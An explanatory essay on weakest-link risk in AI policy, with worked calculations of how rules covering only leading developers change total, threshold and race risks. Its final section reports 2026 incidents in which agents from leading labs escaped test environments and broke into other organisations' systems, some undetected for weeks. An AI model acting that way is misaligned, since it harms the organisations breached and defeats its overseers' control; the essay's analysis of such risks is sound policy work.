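# Weakest-link risk in AI and whether covering only the leading developers still reduces it

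## Weakest-link risk and rules that reach only some developers

Weakest-link risk is risk whose size depends entirely on the least careful of the people or organisations able to cause the harm. The term comes from economics. In AI policy, it describes the worry that if several developers of the most powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, the most reckless one may determine the outcome for everybody, however well the others behave.

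The worry matters because AI rules seldom reach every developer. A national law has limited force abroad, a treaty binds only the states that sign it, and a company's safety policy binds only that company. Developers bound by a rule are *covered*, and all others are *uncovered*. *Partial coverage* means that a rule binds only some of the developers able to cause the harm, usually the leading ones. People who disagree on most other AI policy questions agree that partial coverage is close to worthless.

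### The case that partial coverage is pointless

The blogger dynomight makes the argument with a story in *The second system problem*. A careful person solves the very hard problem of building an AI that would never hurt anyone, and successfully builds it. A neighbour sees how useful it is and makes one too, but sloppily, and everyone dies. This can happen without any malice from the neighbour, and the first builder's success doesn't prevent it, because a safe method only prevents harm from people who use it.

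Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Many developers can build dangerous systems, or soon will.
2. Care costs something. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expected responsible development to take more time and money than incautious development, and so to cost most where being first is worth most.
3. One failure is enough, and nobody can undo it.
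4. A rule with gaps binds mainly the developers who would have been careful anyway.

If all four hold, binding the careful developers changes nothing, and may even do harm by slowing them down and leaving careless developers a larger share of the field. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, a 2025 analysis of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, observes that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous ones.

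Those who want a worldwide halt build on this idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with methods like today's, everyone will die (quoted in Lawfare). A speaker presenting a draft treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* concluded that the treaty must apply everywhere because the danger can start anywhere. Some states might refuse to join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues that no government that understood the threat would want to race ahead, and that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. This answer depends on governments understanding the threat, and one that thinks disaster is unlikely, or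 that its own engineers can avoid it, still has a reason to stay out.

The same premise can also be used to argue against restrictions. A commenter on dynomight's essay believes that nobody can prevent harmful AI in the long run, and that trying is counterproductive because restrictions would burden ethical developers while unethical ones evade them. Economists call this adverse selection. The commenter thinks society should stop trying to control who builds what and instead put that effort into tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials.

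The two camps disagree about whether anyone can achieve full coverage. Apart from some dissenters, they largely agree about partial coverage. One supporter of a global ban concludes in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* that weak rules are worth having, though much less than strong ones.

### Totals, minimums and maximums

The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave the idea its standard form. His subject was public goods, which are things such as flood protection that benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, $X$, is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer pointed out two other possibilities, so that for contributions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ there are three rules:

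- **Total:** $X = x_1 + \dots + x_n$. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall whose strength depends on the combined effort of its builders.
- **Smallest:** $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Hirshleifer's own example, which Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells, is a low island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone.
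- **Largest:** $X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Varian's city now has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Real regimes differ in the same way. Developed countries phased out ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons by 1995, and the world as a whole did so by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Every tonne that the developed countries avoided early helped, because ozone protection depends on the combined cuts of all countries. Smallpox eradication depends on the country that does least, since one infected country could reinfect its neighbours. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that a World Health Organization conference in 1960 urged countries to synchronise their campaigns for this reason.

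The comparison between AI and smallpox holds only in part. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) likens unsafe development to disease because a system built in one place could endanger people everywhere. But it treats shared safety standards as depending on combined effort, and breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended) as depending on the best single contribution.

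The argument also has an internal gap, because "one failure is enough" does not mean that only the worst developer matters. If ten developers each have some independent chance of causing a disaster, making any of them safer lowers the overall chance, even though one disaster is enough. This is *cumulative risk*, to which each developer adds its own chance of disaster or its own share of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance as a way to govern AI companies, makes the familiar point that more developers mean higher odds of a catastrophic error. That point relies on adding up the developers' chances, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the careful developers' chances are irrelevant. Another possibility is *threshold risk*, in which the danger stays small until some developer reaches a certain capability without adequate safeguards or defences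 in place, and is catastrophic from then on. In that case, it matters when developers reach that capability as well as how careful they are.

When safety does depend on the least careful participant, the theory gives grounds for both more and less pessimism than the pointlessness argument. In Varian's model, nobody has a reason to be more careful than the least careful participant, because extra effort adds no protection. Adding participants with differing costs makes the system less reliable, since there is more chance that one of them finds care very expensive. (Under the total rule, adding participants makes the system more reliable.) But if one participant moves first and the others can see its effort, they will match it up to the level that the least motivated of them wants. Hirshleifer also found that people under-supply weakest-link goods less badly than ordinary ones.

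How far this applies to AI is doubtful, because companies in a commercial race lose more by being careful when their rivals are not. In Varian's model, what each party gives up to be careful does not depend on what the others do.

Brooks makes a more basic objection to the dyke example. An islander could build a wall around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On a square island shared by two people, this takes three lengths of wall instead of two and costs half as much again, but it keeps him dry whatever the neighbour does. So whether the weakest link determines a risk depends partly on whether potential victims can protect themselves. They probably can against some uses of AI, but Dynomight doubts that they could against a system much smarter than people. In Dynomight's example, humanity splits into isolated cells to stop an engineered virus, and the AI makes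 one that birds carry.

### Leaders, followers and two routes to catastrophe

A *leading developer* is one of the few companies whose models are at or near the highest capability at a given date. A *follower* reaches the same capability after a *lag* of some months. Askell and colleagues noted that late entrants to a market can free-ride on the front-runner's research. In AI, a follower may use the leaders' outputs, methods and published results to advance faster than it could alone. This is *drafting*, by analogy with a cyclist riding in another's slipstream.

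Some developers publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A law can bind the company before it publishes, but afterwards the company cannot withdraw the model or enforce its safeguards, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can train the safeguards away. Each such release multiplies the number of people that a rule working through a handful of companies would have to reach.

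*Leakage* is the movement of users, staff, money or risky work from covered to uncovered developers because of the rule. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" when developers move their activities to places with lighter rules. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, faced the same problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that they restricted trade in the banned substances so that firms could not relocate to a country outside the treaty and keep selling to countries inside it. A rule without a similar provision can lose part of its benefit, or all of it if the work moves to much less careful developers.

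The harm can come from *misuse*, where people deliberately use an AI system to do damage, for instance to write malware or design a biological weapon. It can also come from *loss of control*, where the system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar distinction when they asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. One of their categories covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon. Another, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm that could come about through misuse, through a system with the wrong goals or by accident. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as they were, and a 16.6% chance that competition between developers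 would.

Those figures are averages of opinion, and "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far below extinction. The world could suffer a $100 billion loss several times. Those harms would add up, so preventing one is worth something even if another follows.

The two routes also expose different weaknesses in a rule that covers only some developers. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try several developers, so one company's refusals achieve little if a rival offers a comparable model without them. Loss of control can begin inside any developer, including one the rule covers, without a customer's involvement.

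### Four ways partial coverage might still pay

A rule that covers only some developers could make their systems less dangerous, delay dangerous capabilities, spread careful habits to other developers, or give defenders a head start over attackers. Each is a factual claim that would need its own evidence.

Covering only the leading developers could reduce risk directly, because they could cause a disaster themselves and, until others catch up, may be the only ones with a given capability. Evidence of this benefit would be fewer or milder dangerous incidents at those companies after a rule took effect, or better results on safety tests, without safety worsening to match elsewhere. A published policy is weak evidence on its own, because the analysis of OpenAI's framework found that the document did not guarantee any particular safety practice. The benefit would be small if serious incidents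 came overwhelmingly from uncovered developers.

How long rules that cover only the leaders delay a capability depends heavily on how much followers rely on the leaders' results. If followers mostly copy those results, slowing the leaders leaves them less to copy and slows the whole field. If followers advance independently, stopping the leaders delays a capability by no more than the followers' lag behind them. The relevant evidence is the size of that lag over several years and how followers' progress changes when leaders hold back or keep their methods secret. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* adds two ways to slow others directly, limits on chip exports and security rules that keep rivals from stealing a model's parameters. Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time, so evidence of delay should come with evidence that people finished safety research, built defences or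 signed agreements in the interval.

Norms have spread if uncovered developers adopt a practice because the covered ones did, and keep it once it costs them money. Timing alone can't show this, since both groups may be responding to the same scare. Askell and colleagues list conditions that make cooperation more likely, including trust between developers, little to lose if others fail to reciprocate and little to gain by cheating. The last condition isn't met if a follower could take a leader's customers by ignoring the norm. Norms might also spread through politics, if a modest law makes a stronger one easier to pass. The supporter of a global ban who wrote the essay on weak rules looked for research on this and found it inconclusive. A 1983 meta-analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which a small request prepares people for a larger one, had mixed results. A weak law could just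 as easily persuade politicians that they have done enough. The Montreal Protocol did grow from 24 countries to every member of the United Nations, but its trade restrictions may have done more to persuade countries to join than the example set by earlier members.

A *head start* is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it. For example, a leading developer could hold back a model that is good at finding software flaws and let the maintainers of important software use it first. Like Brooks's inner wall, this works without the neighbour's cooperation. Evidence that it helps would be flaws that defenders found and repaired before followers' models could find them, with the repairs installed on the machines at risk. A long list of discovered flaws would be much weaker evidence, because attackers can exploit any that remain unrepaired when the head start ends.

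A head start looks less promising against loss of control. Dynomight considers using a safe AI as a guardian against unsafe ones, but argues that if the measures that keep the guardian safe also make it slower or less capable, it will lose to a system built without them.

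## How much covering the leaders buys: a worked calculation

Suppose that ten developers can each build a system able to cause a catastrophe, and a rule covers the three leaders but not the seven followers. The rule's benefit depends on how the developers' conduct combines, and it can range from none to complete protection. The figures for these developers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the yearly chance that an AI company causes a disaster.

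### When only the lowest level of care counts

This calculation assigns each of ten developers a level of care between 0 and 10. The leaders are at 6 and the followers range from 2 to 5. If safety equals the lowest level, it is 2. A rule that raises the leaders to 9 leaves safety at 2, so the leaders' spending on compliance does not improve it.

Economists who study computer security sometimes calculate risk as $e^{-\min(x_1, \dots, x_n)}$, where each $x_i$ is one participant's level of care. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) uses this function to model an attacker who gets into a network through its least protected computer. If the lowest of ten levels is 2, the risk is $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, however high the other nine are.

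A risk is weakest-link only when all ten developers are guarding against the same thing and an attacker seeks out the one with the weakest safeguards. A would-be bioterrorist who tries one chatbot after another until one helps fits this fairly well, as does a thief after a secret that all ten companies hold. An accident inside a company's own laboratory doesn't fit, because nobody chooses where it happens.

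Even under the minimum rule, covering the leaders helps if one of them is the least careful developer. With the leaders at 1 and the followers still starting at 2, raising the leaders to 9 lifts the minimum from 1 to 2 and cuts the risk from about 36.8% to 13.5%. The leaders' other seven points of extra care don't reduce the risk further. Partial coverage is therefore pointless only if safety depends on the minimum and the least careful developer isn't covered.

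If both hold, the leaders' example won't help either. By Varian's reasoning, no follower gains by being more careful than the least careful of the other followers, and a change in the leaders' behavior doesn't affect how careful that follower is.

### Separate chances of disaster

Accidents combine differently. Let developer $i$ have a chance $p_i$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The world gets through the year only if all ten developers do, so the total risk is

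$$P = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n).$$

This calculation uses the base case in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), an economic model of competing developers. If each of the three leaders carries a 3% risk a year and each of the seven followers carries 1%, the chance of getting through the year is $0.97^3 \times 0.99^7 \approx 0.851$, so the total risk is about 14.9%. If the rule cuts each leader's risk to 1%, the chance of getting through rises to $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. The total risk then falls by more than a third, to about 9.6%, even though the seven followers have changed nothing.

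In that example the leaders are the more dangerous group, which is plausible if danger grows with capability. If the leaders are instead more careful, at 1% compared with 3% for the followers, the total risk starts at about 21.6%. Cutting the leaders' risk by two thirds, as before, lowers the total only to about 20.0%, and eliminating their risk entirely would still leave it at 19.2%.

One failure is enough in both examples, but the total risk depends on every developer's chance of failing. So the rule reduces the risk a little even in the second example, where it covers none of the least careful developers.

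The benefit equals the chance that no follower causes a disaster multiplied by the fall in the chance that at least one leader does. In the first example, that is 0.932 times 5.8 percentage points, or 5.4 points. In the second, it is 0.808 times 2.0 points, or 1.6 points.

The same product shows that covering only the leaders is nearly pointless if the followers are dangerous enough. If each of the seven followers had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance that none of them caused one in a given year would be under 1%, and the leaders' improvement in the first example would lower the total risk by less than 0.05 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that any group building superintelligence with today's methods would kill everyone is an assumption of this kind, at least once followers can build it. The disagreement is then about how dangerous the followers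 are, and showing that the rule leaves some developers out doesn't settle it.

These chances add up even if no developer is reckless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning developers judge separately whether a system is safe to release, and one of them wrongly decides that it is and releases it.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also considers a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. If developer $i$ wins with probability $w_i$, the total risk is $w_1p_1 + \dots + w_np_n$, where each $p_i$ is now the chance of disaster if that developer wins. Suppose the leaders together have a 90% chance of winning, and take the careful leaders and careless followers again. The risk starts at 1.2%, and cutting the leaders' part of it by two thirds halves the total to 0.6%. Covering the leaders helps far more here because they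 will probably win.

But if the rule slows the leaders so much that their combined chance of winning drops to 50%, the risk rises to about 1.7%. The break-even point is a 67.5% chance of winning. Below that, the risk is higher than it would be without the rule, even though every covered developer is more careful.

### How much leakage would cancel the benefit

Leakage raises the followers' risk while the rule lowers the leaders'. Suppose $k$ leaders go from a yearly risk of $p$ to $p'$, and $m$ followers start at $q$. The followers' risk at which the benefit disappears is

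$$q' = 1 - (1 - q)\left(\frac{1 - p}{1 - p'}\right)^{k/m}.$$

In the first example $q'$ is about 1.9%, so the followers would have to become almost twice as dangerous to cancel the gain. Simple addition gives roughly the same answer. The risk from each of the three leaders fell by two percentage points, and those six points spread over seven followers come to nearly 0.9 points each.

The margin is much smaller in the second example. The leaders' risks fall by only two percentage points in total, and a rise in the followers' risk from 3% to about 3.3% cancels the benefit. A rule that covers the safer part of an industry can therefore do net harm even when leakage is modest.

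The risky work may also spread unevenly. If it all went to one follower in the first example, that company's yearly risk would have to rise from 1% to about 6.9%. That is more than double the risk any leader posed before the rule, so the work would have to move to a developer much less careful than the one it left.

### How long the danger lasts

If the yearly total $P$ stays the same, the risk over $t$ years is $1 - (1 - P)^t$. The two examples then look like this, with the risk before the rule on the left of each pair and the risk after it on the right:

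| Yearly risk of each developer | One year | Three years | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders cut from 3% to 1%, followers at 1% | 14.9% → 9.6% | 38.4% → 26.0% | 80.2% → 63.4% | 99.2% → 95.1% |
| Leaders cut from 1% to a third of 1%, followers at 3% | 21.6% → 20.0% | 51.8% → 48.8% | 91.2% → 89.3% | 99.9% → 99.9% |

In the first row, the rule's benefit grows to about 17 percentage points after eight years and then shrinks. If nothing ever ends the danger, catastrophe becomes practically certain with or without the rule, and the rule only lengthens the average wait from about 6.7 years to 10.5. If something ends the danger within a few years, such as a reliable way of making advanced systems safe or an agreement that also covers the followers, the rule may determine whether the world avoids catastrophe until then.

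A yearly rate also assumes that danger builds up over time. The economist Gan (2026) separates two sources of danger in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability.

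The difference matters for any rule that works by slowing developers down. A slower route to the same capability adds months of state hazard but no steps, and it leaves more time for safety research before each step. In Gan's illustrative figures, a year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Without this benefit, slowing down only increases the risk in Gan's model, because dangerous systems stay in use for longer.

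Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that the danger ends at the second milestone, because an AI that capable, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. If the worst danger instead starts at that point, slowing down would probably achieve less than Gan's figures imply, unless the extra time also makes that AI safer.

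### Thresholds and head starts

With threshold risk, there is little danger until some developer reaches a particular capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower this way. The follower poses no danger of catastrophe until it reaches the threshold. It then becomes an independent source of danger, and the formula for separate chances applies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threshold rises as safety research advances, and the danger depends on how far the leader's capability exceeds it. In one pattern of behaviour in that model, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, so the pause lasts no longer than the lead.

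Defences can also change where the threshold lies. Take a capability that attackers can use and defenders can block, such as finding flaws in software. Let $T$ be the number of months that defenders need, once they have the capability, to get protection into place. Let $H$ be their head start over attackers. The world is then exposed for

$$\max(0,\; T - H) \text{ months.}$$

If $T$ is nine months, a four-month head start leaves five months of exposure, a six-month head start leaves three, and a ten-month head start leaves none. Each month of head start up to the ninth removes a month of exposure, so even a head start shorter than $T$ helps. A head start of $T$ or longer gives full protection against that capability, however careless the followers are.

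$T$ has to include the time to install the repairs as well as write them, which according to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) can take from a few days to several months. The head start can be shorter than it looks. Attackers didn't have Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to selected defenders in 2026, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that they could see every flaw those defenders published.

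Fixed values of $T$ and $H$ make a head start look more dependable than it is, because neither side knows when the other will finish. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats both times as random. If defenders deploy protection at an average rate $\mu$, attackers acquire a substitute for the withheld model at a rate $\lambda$, and the developer releases the model to everyone after a time $\tau$, the chance that the defenders finish before attackers get the capability by either route is

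$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right).$$

In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average, and attackers take three months to get a substitute. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time. Making the window permanent raises the chance only to 11.1%, because attackers usually have their substitute long before the year ends.

The same assumptions change the nine-month example, if the developer never releases the model and the times are averages:

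| Head start $H$ | Exposure if both times are fixed | Chance that defenders finish first | Average exposure if both times are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | 31% | 6.2 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 40% | 5.4 months |
| 10 months | 0 months | 53% | 4.3 months |

A ten-month head start on a nine-month job gives defenders only slightly better than even odds of finishing in time. Commey's assumption probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because it makes an attacker equally likely to succeed in any month, including the first. Real cases should fall between the fixed and random figures. Defenders still want a head start much longer than the time they expect to need.

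Commey considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the model, through its own research or by theft. Defenders get no head start against that state, and withholding the model only deprives those who are not on the developer's list. Withholding it may still be worthwhile to stop less capable criminals.

Holding back a finished model and slowing its training have different effects on $H$. We assume that followers match a leader's dangerous model $L$ months after the leader would normally finish it. If the leader offers it to everybody at once, attackers and defenders get it together and $H$ is zero. If the leader gives it only to defenders, attackers have to wait for a follower's version, a theft or a leak, so $H$ can be as long as $L$.

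Now suppose that the leader trains the model $d$ months more slowly, and then gives it to defenders first. The defenders also get it $d$ months later. If the followers lose a fraction $f$ of the leader's delay, because they rely partly on the leader's results, the head start is at most

$$H = L - (1 - f)d.$$

With the followers six months behind and the leader delayed by three months, the head start shrinks to three months if the followers advance independently, and stays at six if they depend completely on the leader. So slowing the training cannot lengthen this head start and may shorten it. Slowing can still help with defences that don't need the new model, such as better backups, because any delay to the followers leaves more time to put those defences in place.

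If no defence exists, $T$ is infinite and no head start is long enough, so slowing the leaders can only delay the danger. If the danger begins when the first developer reaches the threshold, slowing the leaders by $d$ months postpones it by $d$ or $L + fd$ months, whichever is shorter. With a six-month lag, a one-year slowdown gains six months if the followers are independent, and the full year if they are delayed half as much as the leaders. The value of this extra time depends on what else might happen during it. If each year brought a one-in-ten chance of finding a defence or reaching a wider agreement, a six-month delay would give about a 5% chance of escaping the danger.

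### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

So far, catastrophe has meant a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" view, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. One example is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

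A decisive catastrophe starts from one system whose effects spread almost everywhere, and it accelerates immediately. An accumulative catastrophe starts from many lesser systems whose effects spread through particular sectors and then converge, and it slowly wears away society's ability to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second path with a scenario set in 2040. Years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and economies fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived then cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

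A decisive catastrophe can involve cumulative risk, if any of ten developers might set it off and each adds its own chance. It can also involve threshold risk, if only systems above a certain capability could cause it. Cumulative risk is therefore different from the accumulative path, despite the similar names, and the suddenness of a catastrophe doesn't imply that the least careful developer alone determines the danger.

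Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much each developer contributes to either kind of catastrophe, but the accumulative kind is closest to Hirshleifer's total, in which everyone's contributions are added together, with a breaking point added. Suppose that each of three leaders causes three units of harm a year and each of seven followers causes one, for a yearly total of 16, and that society collapses when the accumulated harm reaches 80. Cutting each leader's harm to one unit a year lowers the yearly total to 10 and postpones the collapse from year five to year eight.

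If society repairs 10 units of harm a year, the damage without the rule still grows by 6 units a year and reaches 80 after about 13 years. With the rule, the damage doesn't grow, so covering three of the ten developers prevents the catastrophe.

That result depends on convenient numbers and assumes that harms simply add up. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, harms amplify one another, and society becomes less able to repair the damage as it mounts. A rule adopted early might then prevent a collapse that the same rule could not stop ten years later. The scenario is a thought experiment, though. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the breaking point lies and expects early-warning monitoring to need a lot of development.

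Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive catastrophes, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings for accumulative ones. A rule for three leading developers is closer to central control, and it would miss much of the harm that arises when other companies use AI.

Covering only those other companies can also cause problems. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. In this model, weak rules imposed only on the specialist can backfire, while suitable standards for both can produce better safety and performance than no rules or rules for only one of them.

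### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula for separate chances assumes that the developers' failures are independent, but real developers use similar training methods and may share blind spots. In the extreme case, any circumstances that cause a safer developer to fail also cause every less safe one to fail, so the total risk equals the highest individual risk. In the first example, covering the leaders lowers that risk from 3% to 1%. In the second, it stays at 3% because the followers already had the highest risk.

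So the weakest-link result can still hold for accidents, if failures overlap completely and the rule doesn't cover the most dangerous developers. However much failures overlap, the total risk is between the highest individual risk and the sum of all of them. In the first example, that is 3% to 16% before the rule and 1% to 10% after it.

Commey's formula for head starts has a similar weakness, since it leaves out shocks that affect everyone at once, such as a single theft that gives many groups of attackers the model on the same day.

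The probabilities are unknown. Gan cites medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers and a figure of 75% for development at full speed, but these don't measure the same thing. When the risks are small, though, the proportion by which the rule lowers the total depends more on the leaders' share of it than on its size. If every risk in the first example were ten times smaller, the rule would lower the yearly total from about 1.6% to 1.0%, nearly the same proportion as before.

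The ten-year figures are less robust. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or about 29.9%, which still averages 14.9%. The ten-year risk is then about 49% instead of 80%. If the rule cuts the yearly risk by the same proportion as before, it lowers the ten-year risk by between four and five percentage points instead of 17. The reduction is smaller because catastrophe is likely even with the rule if the yearly risk starts at 29.9%, and there is nothing to prevent if it is zero.

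Finally, developers react to one another. In Gan's model, three laboratories add to a shared risk, and each begins by using half of its computing power to make its systems more capable. When one slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut their share to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule covered all three. Gan stresses that this is only 27% of the common rule's benefit. The reduction is still large, and most of it doesn't depend on the other two slowing down. If they had kept up their pace, the same formula would put the risk at about 61%.

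Rivals can also react by speeding up. Gan finds that they do this in response to a small slowdown if the prize for winning is modest compared with what each laboratory has at stake anyway. When safety research in Gan's model becomes more productive, the laboratories race faster, which cancels 26 to 34% of the safety gain. If the leaders in the ten-developer example did the same, the yearly risk would fall from 14.9% to around 11% instead of 9.6%. These figures come from an invented scenario, and Gan's laboratories choose one pace and stick to it, so they can't respond as events unfold.

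*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too. Restraint by the covered developers might similarly lower the followers' risk as well as their own. A calculation that holds the followers' risk fixed leaves out this effect.

Developers may also react to accidents and near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses the parts of a single company's AI system, rejects the formula $1 - (1 - p)^n$ as naive partly for this reason. If one system clearly tries and fails to escape its developer's control, the developer will probably watch similar systems more closely or, in the extreme case, withdraw them all. The risk is then roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any.

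An industry can learn in the same way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all and set up a body to inspect each other's plants. The ten-developer calculation leaves out this kind of response. A warning at a covered AI developer would lower the followers' risk only if the followers heard about it and had a reason to act.

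## The 2026 break-ins by leading laboratories' own agents

In the ten-developer calculation, covering the leaders helped most when the leaders were themselves a large source of danger. Events in 2026 gave some evidence that they are. AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems without any criminal telling them to, while working for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and reportedly Meta.

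### Whose agents, and who was affected

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said they were trying to get the answers to the test. They also got into one account on each of four other online services. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently launched, and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that protect its public products, to measure the most they could do.

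Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*, the agents left the test environment around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff found traces in their logs on the weekend of 18 July. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already gone to the FBI. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

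Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on the company's own technical review, that OpenAI had missed these signs for weeks before the breach. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their review leaves out most of the period in which OpenAI missed the signs.

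In June, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *The Tireless Threat* (2026), from the newsletter AI Central, reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then confirmed the incident at the United Nations. Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI had known for three months or learned of it only in August.

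OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving an outside contractor's environment and had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reported that the earliest case dated from April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

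A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Cross (2026) says in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that the institute saw such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

The Google and Meta cases arose in tests run with the security firm Irregular. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to AI Central, the testers had invented a target whose web address belonged to a real company, and had left the test connected to the internet. The Meta case is the least well documented, and Cross includes it among the companies' own disclosures but gives little detail.

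The known cases are probably a small part of the total. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number includes incidents of unknown seriousness, and in July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

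### Real danger at covered developers

A rule covering only leading developers would apply to all four companies. They had safety teams and published safety policies, but their agents still broke into other people's systems, in some cases for months before anyone at the company knew. This counts against the premise that a rule with gaps binds mainly developers who would have been careful anyway.

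No one died and the damage was modest, so the incidents provide little direct evidence about catastrophe. They matter because they were small losses of control, in which the models did something their developers did not want and the developers were slow to find out.

Most of the known break-ins happened in tests with safeguards deliberately switched off, which may make the companies look more dangerous than they are in ordinary operation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards for its next model, says that the protections on the company's public products would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But leading developers need to run such tests on their most capable models to learn what those models can do, so the danger comes from a normal part of their work.

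A rule that required checks only before a model's release would have missed OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI never planned to release it. If the checks covered only the developers' own premises, they could have missed faults at the contractors who ran some of the tests. Required audits would also have to be better than those the companies already carried out. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning that its models would misbehave this badly.

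### Why followers' silence proves little

The list contains no Chinese company and no small one. Two things could explain this, and they have different implications for whether followers are safer, or at least whether most of the danger lies with the leaders.

One explanation is that leaders' agents are more capable and can escape environments that would hold weaker ones. If so, the leaders are more dangerous now, and followers will become dangerous too as they catch up. The other explanation is that leaders look harder for incidents and face more outside scrutiny, in which case followers may already be having similar incidents that nobody has reported.

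The known cases suggest that detecting break-ins depends heavily on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic found its April intrusion only after a rival's announcement prompted it to search, and Google disclosed its case four months after the event. A company with fewer staff to read its logs might never have found either. Legal duties to report incidents also differ from place to place. In August, the White House told American companies that its new voluntary testing programme would leave out their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

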